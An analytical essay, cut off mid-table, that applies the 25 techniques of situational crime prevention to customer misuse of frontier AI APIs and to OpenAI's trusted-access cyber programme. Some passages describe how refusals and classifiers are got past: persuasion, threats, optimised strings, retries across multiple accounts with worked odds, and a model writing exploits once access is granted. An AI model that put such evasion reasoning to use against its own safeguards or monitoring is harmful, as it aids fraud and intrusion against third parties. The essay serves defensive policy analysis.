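# Situational crime prevention and the misuse of frontier AI APIs

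## The 25 techniques and the offender they assume

Situational crime prevention is an approach within criminology that tries to stop a specific kind of crime by changing the immediate setting in which people commit it. For example, a steering lock makes a car harder to steal, and a second clerk on the night shift makes a convenience store riskier to rob. These measures don't reform potential offenders, and their designers don't need to know anything about those people's upbringing or character. Most research in criminology focuses instead on why some people become offenders.

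The approach developed around cars, buses, banks and housing estates, and its best-known tool is a list of 25 techniques that the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke published in 2003. Companies that sell access to advanced AI now have a crime problem too. A frontier model is one at the current limit of what AI can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines that limit by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the limit moves as the technology advances. Businesses commonly reach such a model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the company that offers the model (the provider), which runs the model on its own computers and returns an answer. The customer never holds the model, and every request passes through the provider's machines.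 Misuse is the use of a model by a person or group to cause harm or break the law.

In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) formally defines the approach as measures that reduce opportunities for a highly specific form of crime. These measures manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment, as systematically and permanently as possible, so that a wide range of offenders judge the crime to be more difficult, more risky, less rewarding or less excusable.

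Situational prevention needs a narrower category than "burglary". Clarke cites a study of one British city in which Barry Poyner and Barry Webb found that burglars after cash and jewellery mostly went on foot to older houses near the centre, while burglars after televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Better locks and closer watch at the point of entry suited the first problem, while the second called for making parking places and roads visible to residents.

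Clarke also thought prevention should fall to the organisations whose products and services create openings for crime, such as shops, schools, transit systems and phone companies, rather than to the police and courts. Phone companies are probably the closest parallel in his book to an AI provider, since they too sell remote access to a machine they control. In two cases, phone abuse fell or stopped without anyone having to find out what was wrong with the callers. When New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which shows the caller's number to the person answering, obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25 percent. At a Manhattan bus terminal, reprogramming the pay phones closed off illicit access to toll lines and ended a fraud worth millions of dollars.

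### From 12 techniques to 25

Situational crime prevention grew out of work by the research unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which studied whether correctional treatment reformed offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. The results were poor, but the researchers noticed that whether a boy ran away or offended again during his stay at a hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. They reasoned that if this was true of misconduct inside an institution, it might also be true of ordinary crime outside one.

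Clarke's 1992 classification, which reworked an earlier one from 1980, had 12 techniques, four under each of three headings: "increase the effort", "increase the risk" and "reduce the reward". By 1997 he and Ross Homel had expanded it to 16. They left eight techniques alone, modified four, and added four under a new heading, "remove excuses". By then, people were already applying situational measures to tax evasion, drunk driving, sexual harassment and theft from employers, offences that respectable people commit and then explain away ("I was just borrowing it").

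Clarke saw that adding measures that work on guilt could turn into attempts to improve people's characters, which the approach had set out to avoid. He and Homel therefore kept only measures that reach people at the moment of decision. A notice reading "Shoplifting is stealing" counts as situational on the wall of a shop that thieves favour, but not on a school notice board.

The last expansion, to 25 techniques, was a response to Richard Wortley, who had worked on the control of prisons. In 2001 he argued that the classification covered only half of the ways situations influence crime, and he proposed 16 further techniques for the other half. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, disputed much of his theory but adopted most of his techniques, largely in a fifth column called "reduce provocations". Police and crime-prevention trainers know the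 resulting grid from the one-page sheet *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Group | The five techniques | A physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Target harden; control access to facilities; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Anti-robbery screens on a counter |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; utilize place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Driver IDs in taxis |
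| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Ink tags that spoil a stolen garment |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustrations and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralize peer pressure; discourage imitation | Separate enclosures for rival soccer fans |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | Roadside boards that show drivers their speed |

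Some of these measures have had large effects. Clarke reports a conservative estimate that screens on London post office counters cut robberies by 40 percent, and he credits random breath tests in New South Wales with reducing fatal crashes involving alcohol by more than a third. Baggage and passenger screening contributed to a fall in airline hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15. His book is deliberately a collection of successes, so these figures are weaker evidence of the method's typical effect than of its potential.

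The groups overlap, and some measures have moved from one to another as the list was revised. Baggage screening was under "increase the risk" in the 12-technique version and is now under "increase the effort". Hotel registration was first listed as a way to reduce rewards and is now listed as a way to remove excuses. Clarke conceded the overlap, since a barrier that slows a thief down also gives someone more time to catch him. Sorting a new measure into the grid requires a judgment about how it works, and the same measure may work in two ways at once.

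### An offender who weighs the odds

Three of the five headings (effort, risk and reward) only make sense if offenders take these things into account. Clarke and Cornish set out this assumption in the 1980s as the "rational choice perspective", which treats crime as purposeful behaviour. On this view, people commit crimes to get ordinary things such as money, status, sex or excitement, and they make decisions along the way.

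Clarke and Cornish took the idea of rational choice from economics, where Gary Becker had modelled crime mathematically in 1968, but dropped most of the mathematics. Clarke complained that economic models ignored rewards with no cash equivalent, lumped very different crimes together, required data that nobody had, and assumed a careful maximiser when real offenders are often reckless. He and Cornish drew decision diagrams instead of equations. They assumed "bounded" rationality, which is limited by time, ability and information. According to *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, the theory's name is misleading because the theory requires only that offenders seek some benefit, and they may plan badly, take foolish chances and gain nothing.

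Still, a formula helps to show which part of the decision each measure touches. This one is a simplification, closer in spirit to Becker than to Clarke:

**expected gain = (chance of success × benefit) − effort − (chance of being caught × penalty)**

In an invented example, a fraudster opens a $100 account with an online service to run a scheme that would bring in $10,000. The scheme has a 5% chance of working and costs $200 in time and materials. There is a 30% chance that the service will notice and close the account, and losing the account is the only penalty. The expected gain is $270, which is $500 for the chance of success minus $200 for the effort and $30 for the risk, so the fraudster goes ahead.

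If being caught instead cost $5,000, perhaps because the account is tied to a real name and a deposit, the risk term would rise from $30 to $1,500, and the gain of $270 would become a loss of $1,200. Nothing else would change, including the service's ability to spot fraud.

In the first version of the example, where the offender has only $100 at stake, better detection cannot deter them. Even if the service caught the scheme every time, but too late to stop it, the expected gain after the $100 penalty would still be $200. With $5,000 at stake, any chance of detection above 6% turns the scheme into a loss. Risk and penalty are multiplied together, so raising one does very little while the other is near zero. Changing the other terms would work better against the $100 fraudster, for instance by adding more than $270 of effort or pushing the chance of success below 2.3%.

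The formula is misleading because it treats doubling the chance of being caught as equivalent to doubling the penalty, and real offenders apparently don't. Clarke writes that interviews with offenders have shown that they pay much closer attention to the immediate chance of getting caught than to the punishment that might follow. He concluded that making offenders fear capture is more efficient than raising sentences. In an anecdote in the police manual, the researcher Martin Gill asked an experienced offender in prison whether he had expected to get caught. The man found the question stupid, because he wouldn't have committed the crime if he had expected that.

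The numbers in the formula are therefore the offender's beliefs. By 1997 Clarke had reworded his headings to match, changing "increasing the effort" to "increasing perceived effort". The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* singles this out as the important change of that year. The chapter also describes a scheme in three South Wales villages where householders marked their property, with door-to-door police visits and heavy press coverage. The researcher Gloria Laycock argued that the publicity caused the fall in burglaries. Local burglars came to believe that the marking raised their risk and gave up burglaries, though their real risk had not risen.

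The same chapter calls this a "very weak" version of rational choice, meaning that it assumes little rationality in offenders, and adds that situational measures mostly act at the margin. Few of them make a crime impossible, but they make it slightly less worthwhile, which deters people for whom it was only just worth committing. A determined offender who expects a large gain may carry on anyway.

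Offenders also make decisions in sequence. Cornish used the term "crime script" for the ordered steps of a crime, and his example was a joyride: gather tools, enter the car park, loiter, choose a car, approach it, break in, start it, reverse out, leave. Each step has its own effort and risk, and a failure at any one of them (the driver returns, the gates close for the night) can end the crime.

A measure can also send a joyrider to the next car park. This is displacement, the shift of blocked offending to another place, target, method or tool, and it is the standard objection to all 25 techniques. *Situational measures and mechanisms* distinguishes six forms, in which the place, the target, the time, the technique, the type of crime or the offender changes. In the last form, someone else commits the crime that the first person gave up. In terms of the formula, an offender compares the blocked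 crime with the next best one, so displacement is likely when the next best is nearly as good. Reviews of physical crime have generally found displacement to be partial, though critics long assumed that it would cancel any benefit. There is also an opposite effect, "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls in places that the measure doesn't cover.

### Wortley's critique and the reply

The early situational writers assumed an offender who was already motivated and left the origin of the motive to other criminologists. Wortley objected that the setting itself can supply the motive. In many cases, he wrote, situations matter "because they actively bring on behaviour", and not because a would-be offender can use them to judge the likely outcome.

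He called the features that do this precipitators and sorted them into four kinds. Prompts are cues that make someone think of the act, such as an open window or other people shoplifting. Pressures are social, such as friends who expect you to join in or a boss who tells you to falsify the accounts. Permissions weaken a moral rule, as when everyone seems to be taking bribes. Provocations cause stress or anger, through crowding, noise, broken equipment or invasions of privacy. Wortley divided each kind into four subtypes and matched each subtype with a countermeasure, producing a four-by-four table to set beside Clarke's.

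The table was based on a two-stage model, in which the situation first readies a person to offend and the person then weighs costs and benefits. Controlling the precipitators well enough prevents the second stage. Wortley also concluded that controlling precipitators and controlling opportunity can work against each other. Locks, screens and dictatorial notices are easy to see and can feel like a challenge, so too much opportunity control may increase the pressure to offend.

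Cornish and Clarke accepted that situational measures can backfire, that precipitators exist, and that many of Wortley's techniques were sound. But for several reasons, they did not accept that precipitators deserve equal standing with opportunities.

One concerns where motives come from. "Offenders are not clockwork toys waiting to be motivated," they wrote. In their view, people bring long-standing needs into each new setting, and a provocation mostly sets off a motive that was already there. Those needs also determine whether someone is provoked at all. An aggressive remark means something different to a therapist than to a young man whose standing on the street depends on his answer.

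Another is that a motivated offender may need to meet an opportunity only once, whereas noise, crowding and petty humiliation usually need many repetitions before they make anyone ready to commit a crime. Cornish and Clarke noted that Wortley's best evidence came from prisons, where unpleasant conditions are constant and inmates can't walk away from them as people do in ordinary life. They allowed exceptions for threats of death or injury, challenges to something central in a person's life, and a final provocation that leads an already motivated person to act.

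Their remaining worry was the practical one that programmes to reduce motivation have often lost focus, whereas situational prevention had achieved its results by not trying to change motivation.

This reply is persuasive about burglars but less so as a general claim, because neither side counted anything. Cornish and Clarke admitted that situations may precipitate some people into crime, and that nobody could yet estimate how many such people there are or how much crime they commit. Clarke had also blurred the line between opportunity and motive in 1998, when he and Marcus Felson argued that opportunity can tempt people with no special disposition to offend. They cited a 1920s experiment in which large numbers of schoolchildren cheated, lied and stole when given the chance. If opportunity can tempt people in this way, the setting supplies at least part of the motive, which is roughly what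 Wortley had said.

Cornish and Clarke called their solution a pragmatic merger. They put most of Wortley's measures against permissions under "remove excuses", and many of those against prompts, pressures and provocations in the new fifth column. They said the order of the columns, which starts with effort, gives some indication of how they ranked the groups.

The merger left open whether the two newer groups fit the formula. They can be made to fit, with some strain, by counting guilt as a drawback of the crime and the release of anger as a benefit that shrinks when nobody has provoked the offender. *Situational measures and mechanisms* sketches this argument but reports that other criminologists, including Wortley, reject it. They hold that moral and emotional cues cause behaviour in their own right, alongside any calculation. The dispute matters in practice because, if guilt is a drawback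 like any other, a large enough reward will outweigh it, and it will have no effect on a person who feels none.

### Three offenders, none of them identified

To make sense of the disagreement, Cornish and Clarke described three kinds of offender that they thought were implicit in different parts of the method. They called these "ideal types", meaning deliberate simplifications.

The predatory offender is the original type. He has already decided to offend before he reaches the scene, has few scruples or none, and looks at the setting only for information about effort, risk and reward. Cornish and Clarke expected only the first three groups of techniques to have much effect on him. At best, he treats a sign that appeals to his conscience as a hint about whether anyone is watching. They recommended treating this offender as the default, the "factory settings" of situational prevention, partly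 because he commits many of the serious and repeated crimes and partly because a defence designed against him is less likely to underestimate the task.

Mundane offenders are ordinary people with consciences and a place in society to lose. They speed, pad their expenses, carry prohibited goods through customs and drive home drunk. Cornish and Clarke describe them as "ambivalently criminal people committing ambiguously criminal acts". Their decision to offend is always provisional, so a well-timed reminder can still change it, and the "remove excuses" techniques should work on them. Beginners may respond to the same techniques. Predatory offenders also commit these minor offences, perhaps more often, but the reminder has no effect on them. Rules that look petty or impossible to enforce can irritate even mundane offenders, and warnings can help thieves. Pickpockets on the London Underground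 told one researcher that they stood near signs about pickpocketing because passengers who read them patted the pocket with the wallet in it.

The provoked offender arrives with no intention of offending but forms one on the spot, in response to pressure or provocation. The "Reduce provocations" group is meant for this type, and Cornish and Clarke expected it to matter mainly in prisons and other places that people cannot easily leave. The older techniques also have some effect on provoked offenders, because they usually still consider whether the act is worth it. Techniques based on effort, risk and reward are therefore relevant to all three types, while each of the two newer groups depends on a particular type being present.

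Cornish and Clarke did not try to tie the 25 techniques to the three types of offender. They remarked that one of the strengths of situational prevention is that it works on an "unidentified offender", which they called "a helpful fiction". Someone fitting a lock doesn't need to know who will try the door. The fiction keeps attention on the setting and away from speculation about character.

The 25 techniques leave out the offender's name and history but assume a fair amount about his psychology. A camera, for example, deters only someone who notices it, forms a belief about it and cares about the consequences. A few measures work without any of this. The criminologists Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley argued in 2000 that taking away the resources for a crime is a separate mechanism, because it changes what an offender is able to do, whatever he chooses. A burglar who needs a ladder is stopped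 if every ladder in the street is locked up, even if he still wants to break in. Only one of the 25 techniques, "control tools and weapons", is devoted to this idea.

If the offender is unknown, somebody else has to act, and routine activity theory identifies who that could be. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out the theory in 1979. They argued that a predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet when and where no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone who protects the target, such as its owner, a friend, a security guard or a police officer. Later versions added two roles, the handler and the place manager, and *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* defines all three. A handler knows the offender well enough to restrain him, as a parent, a teacher or a probation officer might. A place manager, such as a landlord, a bar owner or a bus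 driver, owns or runs the place where the crime could happen and has some responsibility for behaviour there.

These roles require different knowledge. A handler has to know the offender personally, so a method designed for strangers can't rely on handlers. A guardian has to know what needs protecting. A place manager needs control over the premises and a say in who may use them and how, but doesn't need to know who the offender or victim is. A company that runs a model behind an API has that kind of control over its own service.

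## How the 25 techniques translate to a model API

A provider manages its own API, but most of the harm from misuse happens elsewhere. When a fraudster uses a model to write a fake message from a bank, the victim reads it in an inbox the provider can't see and loses money from an account the provider doesn't run. Which of the 25 techniques a provider can use therefore depends on the API's role in the crime.

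### Tool, target and place

In the fake bank message, the offender uses the API as a tool against a victim elsewhere. In other crimes, the API is the target. A thief may steal a customer's API key, the secret string that identifies the customer's software to the provider. A competitor may collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. An offender can also do both kinds of harm, for example by committing fraud with a stolen key, so that the key's owner is billed and suspected.

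*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) makes the same distinction between crimes that use AI and crimes that exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Morris (2004), in *The future of netcrime now*, a report for the British Home Office, had already sorted online crimes by whether a computer network was the target or an intermediary. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, adds a possible third kind, in which an AI system offends by its own decision. Tong argues that the basic structure of cybercrime still holds for the other two kinds, since a human's criminal intent starts the crime and humans collect the gains.

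The idea of a place also needs some adjustment. Landlords and bar owners are place managers for physical premises. *Utilizing cyberplace managers to prevent and control cybercrimes* extends the role to "cyberplaces", which include servers, websites and virtual worlds, and treats an organisation's security staff as their managers. An API fits this description of a cyberplace.

When someone steals an API key, the provider is in the position of a shopkeeper with a shoplifter. When someone uses the model to extort money from a hospital, the provider is more like a tool-hire shop whose customer burgles a house. The shop can ask for identification, record who hired what, or refuse to hire out a crowbar, but it can't fit a better lock to the house. Similarly, the provider can't secure the places where the rest of the extortion happens, because the hospital, its email company and its bank manage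 them.

Some techniques protect a target by hardening, concealing or removing it, but a model provider can do none of these things to a hospital's network. Newman and Clarke (2003), who adapted situational prevention to online shopping, distinguish between kinds of target in a way that helps with this problem. As Morris explains their terms, the "prime" target is what the offender ultimately wants. A "transitional" target, such as a login screen, is an obstacle on the way. A "convertible" target, such as a stolen card number, is worth having because it makes another offence possible.

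A harmful answer from a model resembles a convertible target. An extortionist wants money, but he first has to get useful help from the model through an API the provider controls. If the target is the model's help, "target hardening" makes sense at the API even when the final victim is far away.

### A crime script for extortion

A crime script sets out a crime step by step, which makes it easier to see where a provider could interrupt it. With a model's help, the offender in this script breaks into an organisation's network, copies its data and demands money for not publishing it.

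| Step | What happens | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | The offender signs up, or buys or steals someone else's access | Sign-up and payment details, which may be false |
| Ask | The offender sends requests, perhaps for code or for a draft of the threat | The full text of each request, but not the purpose |
| Receive | The model answers or declines | The full text of each answer, before the offender gets it |
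| Attack | The offender enters the network, takes the data and threatens the victim | Usually nothing, but a good deal if an AI agent does the work |
| Get paid | The victim pays | Nothing |

The provider can see the first three steps. After the third, the answer is a file on the offender's computer, and the provider can't recall it. Closing the account at that point won't help the current victim, though it may protect later ones.

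Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, list several things generative AI offers criminals, including persuasive text, program code, attacks tailored to a particular victim and automated conversation with victims. They argue that models can help with ransomware, where attackers typically lock up a victim's files and demand payment, from development through to deployment. An offender who relies on a model this heavily will return to it repeatedly, trying something and then asking another question. Each request gives the provider another chance to notice, so a crime that needs 50 requests is more likely to be detected than one that needs a single request.

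A provider can see more of a crime when the offender uses an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. In a common arrangement, the customer's software runs the tools and sends each result back to the model, which then chooses the next step. Delegating the break-in to an agent saves the offender work, but if the model is hosted, a record of the attack passes through the API as it happens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warns in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* that agents may allow persistent, large-scale criminal activity without human oversight.

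A provider can see a request without recognising what it is for. An accountant and a fraudster might both ask a model to translate a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Tong cites an FBI warning that AI translation has reduced the grammar and spelling mistakes that used to give away foreign criminals who targeted Americans. Many of these criminals' translation requests would look harmless individually. The fraudster is more likely to be identifiable from the rest of the account's activity, such as 400 versions of the same reminder under different company names.

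A provider also has to choose which step to obstruct. UK AISI looks for the critical stages of a crime where AI could most improve the offender's chances, which may not be the most visible ones. A ransom note is easy to recognise, but an extortionist who can't get one from a model can write it himself in ten minutes. Refusing to help with the code for the break-in may stop the crime if he can't write that code himself.

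### Earlier adaptations to computer crime

Newman and Clarke applied the 16 techniques of the time to the weak points of e-commerce and looked for ways to raise the risk of detection without unduly intruding on ordinary users' privacy. They replaced "controlling facilitators", the older name for restricting the tools of crime, with "authenticating identity". They expected attempts to increase the risk to offenders to have limited success, because large parts of the internet seemed beyond the reach of any law or penalty.

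Morris used their version to organise the suggestions of a panel of experts, 28 of whom rated 187 proposed responses to online crime on a scale from 1 (most important) to 5. The panel's highest-rated form of target hardening was designing security into products from the start, which averaged 1.63. A proposal to demand more proof of identity from people who open internet accounts or use public terminals averaged 2.30. Some panel members thought anonymity helped offenders greatly. Others objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and feared that such checks would hinder efforts to get more people online. All of these arguments also apply to an AI provider that asks its customers for identification.

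Interest in the approach grew faster than the evidence for it. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR looked for experiments on situational measures against cybercrime. Its *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) reports that the only studies that met its quality standard were about warning banners, the short texts that appear when someone tries to enter a computer system. *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes* (Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, 2023) reviewed 352 articles with all 25 techniques in mind. It found that most of the research used only a few techniques and rarely explained how a technique would reduce the opportunity for a cybercrime. The case for using most of the 25 techniques online therefore rests on analogy with physical crime.

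In *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, Johnson (2024) criticises researchers, police and governments for reacting to new kinds of crime after they appear. He wants them to anticipate crimes, including those that involve AI, and cites online fraud as an example of what can happen when they don't. By survey estimates, online fraud and related offences in the UK are now about as numerous as traditional crimes.

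Nobody appears to have published a full mapping of the 25 techniques onto an AI API, so the table below is this report's own, and another author would probably place some measures differently. *Designing AI to Stop Crime* (Mahmud, 2026) comes close, proposing crime-prevention principles for the design of generative AI platforms. Two other 2026 papers, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* and *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, apply criminology to AI models, but they study rule-breaking by the models, not by customers.

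### The 25 techniques at an API

Two kinds of safeguard make up much of the first group, and *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes both. Developers can train a model further to decline dangerous requests, and they can filter its inputs and outputs. Many of these filters are classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag or block the dangerous ones.

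In the table, "available" means that a provider can use the measure on its own service against the kind of misuse the technique was meant for. "Partial" means that the measure needs help from outsiders, protects only the API itself, or reaches only some of the people or tools involved.

| Group | Technique | Measure at the API | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Target harden | Train the model to refuse harmful requests; run classifiers on requests | Available |
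| Effort | Control access to facilities | Require an account and a key; close accounts that break the rules | Available |
| Effort | Screen exits | Run classifiers on answers before the customer receives them | Available |
| Effort | Deflect offenders | Route risky requests to a weaker model | Available |
| Effort | Control tools and weapons | Leave hazardous material out of the training data; restrict tools such as web access | Partial: customers can connect their own tools |
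| Risk | Extend guardianship | Warn likely victims, banks and other providers about a scheme | Partial: they have to act on the warning |
| Risk | Assist natural surveillance | Give victims, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report misuse | Partial: outsiders can't see the traffic |
| Risk | Reduce anonymity | Verify customers' identity | Available |
| Risk | Utilize place managers | Have cloud resellers and app developers check their own customers | Partial: depends on how carefully they do it |
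| Risk | Strengthen formal surveillance | Monitor traffic across accounts and employ investigators | Available |
| Reward | Conceal targets | Hide the model's raw reasoning, which would help someone copy it | Partial: protects only the model |
| Reward | Remove targets | Replace permanent keys with keys that soon expire | Partial: protects only access to the API |
| Reward | Identify property | Put a watermark in answers | Partial: someone else has to look for it |
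| Reward | Disrupt markets | Take action against sellers of stolen keys | Partial: they trade on other people's sites |
| Reward | Deny benefits | Cancel stolen keys; answer in general terms without the usable detail | Available |
| Provocation | Reduce frustrations and stress | Make fewer mistaken refusals and explain the others | Partial: matters mainly for provoked offenders |
| Provocation | Avoid disputes | None: customers don't meet one another at an API | No counterpart |
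| Provocation | Reduce emotional arousal | Train the model to calm an angry user | Partial: matters mainly for provoked offenders |
| Provocation | Neutralize peer pressure | None: the pressure comes from groups that meet elsewhere | No counterpart |
| Provocation | Discourage imitation | Quickly fix tricks that have become public; leave working details out of reports | Available |
| Excuses | Set rules | Make every customer accept a usage policy | Available |
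| Excuses | Post instructions | Send a warning with the answer to a borderline request | Partial: software may receive it and no person read it |
| Excuses | Alert conscience | Have the customer sign a statement of purpose | Partial: reaches the account holder, not everyone who uses the account |
| Excuses | Assist compliance | Offer approved routes for legitimate researchers | Available |
| Excuses | Control drugs and alcohol | None: the provider can't tell who is drunk, or serve them less | No counterpart |

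Of the 25 techniques, 10 are fully available to an API provider, 12 are partly available and 3 have no counterpart. Four of the five techniques for increasing effort are fully available, but only one of the five for reducing rewards is, because offenders make the effort at the API and collect the reward elsewhere. A shop can fit a coat with an ink tag that ruins it if stolen, but an API provider can't spoil the money an extortionist takes from a hospital.

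An available measure may still do little good. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) models the choices of propagandists who use AI to write their material. It treats a provider's options as changes to the terms of a cost calculation, much like the fraudster's in the account of rational choice. Training the model to comply less often with malicious requests lowers one term, while better detection and heavier penalties raise another. By this analysis, both are mainly useful when no rival open model exists or when propagandists are "sticky", meaning slow to switch. Providers also can't monitor the use of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because users' requests don't pass through a provider's computers.

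The verdicts for target hardening and rule-setting also need qualifying. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that researchers have got past models' refusals with ordinary persuasion, threats, and optimised strings of text added to a request. It found no known way to prevent all misuse, only ways to make it harder, which is the aim of the techniques under "increase the effort". Providers cause some of the weakness themselves, because the more ways they let customers customise a model, the easier it becomes for customers to remove its safeguards.

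*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* found that providers had no technical safeguards against some of the uses their terms prohibited. A rule without a safeguard can still work on a mundane offender, who has a conscience, but a predatory offender will read it only for clues about what the company checks, if they read it at all.

### Measures that fit several techniques

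A classifier that blocks harmful requests increases the effort that misuse takes. If it also reports the attempt to someone who can close the account, it increases the user's risk as well, so it belongs to two groups of techniques. Blocking and reporting together can be much stronger than blocking alone.

Suppose a classifier stops 95 percent of harmful requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. An offender who can retry without penalty has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the provider closes the account at the third blocked request, that chance falls to 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). With five accounts, it rises to 54 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The figures are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since offenders learn from each refusal. But the example shows that the classifier's value depends on how hard it is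 to get another account, which falls under a different row of the table.

Identity verification is the main way to make new accounts scarce, and its place in the grid has changed more than that of most measures. Newman and Clarke put authentication under increasing effort, but "reduce anonymity" is now under increasing risk. Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's system of identity checks for advanced cyber tools, could go under either heading. It could also go under "assist compliance", because a check gives honest security researchers a permitted way to get what they need. Morris noticed the same kind of overlap in 2004. A government website that requires its users to have antivirus software both hardens a target and sets a rule, and giving them the software also makes the rule easier to follow.

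How a provider should judge an identity check depends on whether the check is classed as increasing effort or increasing risk. If it is meant to increase effort, it has worked when a would-be offender gives up at the sign-up page. If it is meant to increase risk, it works only if he believes the name on the account can be traced to him. A forged or borrowed identity gets him past the check and also removes the risk. An honest customer who later turns to crime has already passed the check but still risks being traced.

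Bans are also awkward to classify, because closing an account looks like a punishment. POP Center's *Step 40*, part of the police manual on crime analysis, notes that situational prevention tries to raise the chance of being caught and does not try to change the punishment. It explains that offenders can lower their risk of capture by being careful but can do little about the punishment once caught. The table lists bans under access control because their main use is to keep someone out. A lawsuit against the same customer would be punishment in the ordinary sense, and none of the 25 techniques covers it. The table does include action against people who sell stolen keys, because it makes the keys harder to trade, whatever happens to the sellers.

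*Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives disabling stolen mobile phones as an example of "control tools and weapons", though it seems to fit "deny benefits" better, since a dead phone is also worthless to the thief. Cancelling a stolen API key is almost the same act. This report classifies it under "deny benefits" because the key's only value to the thief is the access it gives. Someone more worried about what the thief might do with that access could put it under "control tools and weapons" instead, as the sheet does with phones.

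Street closures, a standard example of "deflect offenders", turn people away from a place. Routing a risky request to a weaker model diverts the request but not the offender. If the provider tells him about the switch, he may move to another company, which is close to deflection in the original sense. If it doesn't, he may accept a poor answer as the best that AI can do, and the measure then works by denying him a benefit. Switching models without telling him is less likely to send him elsewhere, but it is unfair to legitimate customers whose requests are rerouted, because they get worse work without knowing why.

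A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that software can later detect. The nearest heading is "Identify property", but the match is loose because a brand on a stolen cow identifies its owner, while a watermark on a fraudulent letter shows only that a machine wrote it, and the letter never belonged to the victim. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* lists watermarks as a way to make synthetic content easier to detect online, which would put them among the techniques that increase risk. Unlike most of the measures in the table, a watermark stays with the output when it reaches the place where the harm happens, but it is useful there only if an email company or a social network checks for it.

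The "Utilize place managers" row covers managers other than the provider, because if the provider counted, every technique in the table would belong there. Large cloud companies resell access to AI models that other firms have developed, and many app developers serve thousands of people through one API key. A reseller may know who the customer is when the model's developer doesn't, while the developer may know about a pattern of abuse across many resellers. According to *Utilizing cyberplace managers to prevent and control cybercrimes*, a manager is expected to both monitor behaviour and control it, and each company has half of what that requires.

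Two rows depend on whether a person or software is using the API. People saw the NSCR's warning banners while trying to enter a system. Much of an API's traffic comes from software, which will pass a warning along only if somebody has programmed it to. A provider that wants to appeal to someone's conscience has to do it when a person is present, such as at sign-up or when a customer applies for more access. But Clarke and Homel limited this group of techniques to measures that reach people at the moment of decision, and a customer may sign a declaration months before deciding to misuse the API.

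There is little evidence that API misuse often begins with a provocation, which is the weak point of the provocation group. Refusals are the most likely provocation. GovAI notes that training a model to decline dangerous requests can lead it to decline some harmless ones, and a customer who gets several pointless refusals may look for a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model past its safeguards. This would fit Wortley's point that locks and notices can provoke people, and it would mean that target hardening conflicts with "reduce frustrations". Published prices might be a counterpart to fixed cab fares, an example under "avoid disputes". They would prevent quarrels over bills, but such quarrels seem unlikely to lead to extortion.

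"Control drugs and alcohol" has no counterpart in a model API, partly because its wording is so narrow. The 16-technique list that Morris reproduces uses the broader phrase "controlling disinhibitors", which covers anything that loosens a person's restraint. That would include a model that agrees too readily when a user explains why his victim deserves harm, which a provider could work to correct.

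Cornish and Clarke warned against tying a feature of a setting too closely to one function, since the same cue can mean different things to different offenders. They called the difficulty of finding out how a measure works "the bane of attempts to classify situational techniques definitively". For a physical measure, researchers can at least interview burglars about what put them off, but a provider that blocks a request usually can't tell whether the user gave up, reworded it or went to another model.

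## OpenAI's identity checks for advanced cyber tools

A request to find the weaknesses in a piece of software reads the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from someone planning to attack it. A classifier that sees only the request can't tell the two apart, so a cautious one blocks honest security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for a pilot programme that OpenAI began in February 2026. OpenAI's models would decline fewer requests from security professionals who proved their identity. This applies the technique "reduce anonymity" to software that can break into computers. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products.

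### Three levels of access

In April OpenAI began opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, so different users of the same model could have different limits.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives the example of writing an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a published weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and gave the user instructions for applying for trusted access. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, built a tool for attacking live sites and tested it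 on a local copy.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised penetration tests, and with a few exceptions only businesses and other organisations can get it. OpenAI's help page lists what users in each tier can access.

| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
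|---|---|---|---|
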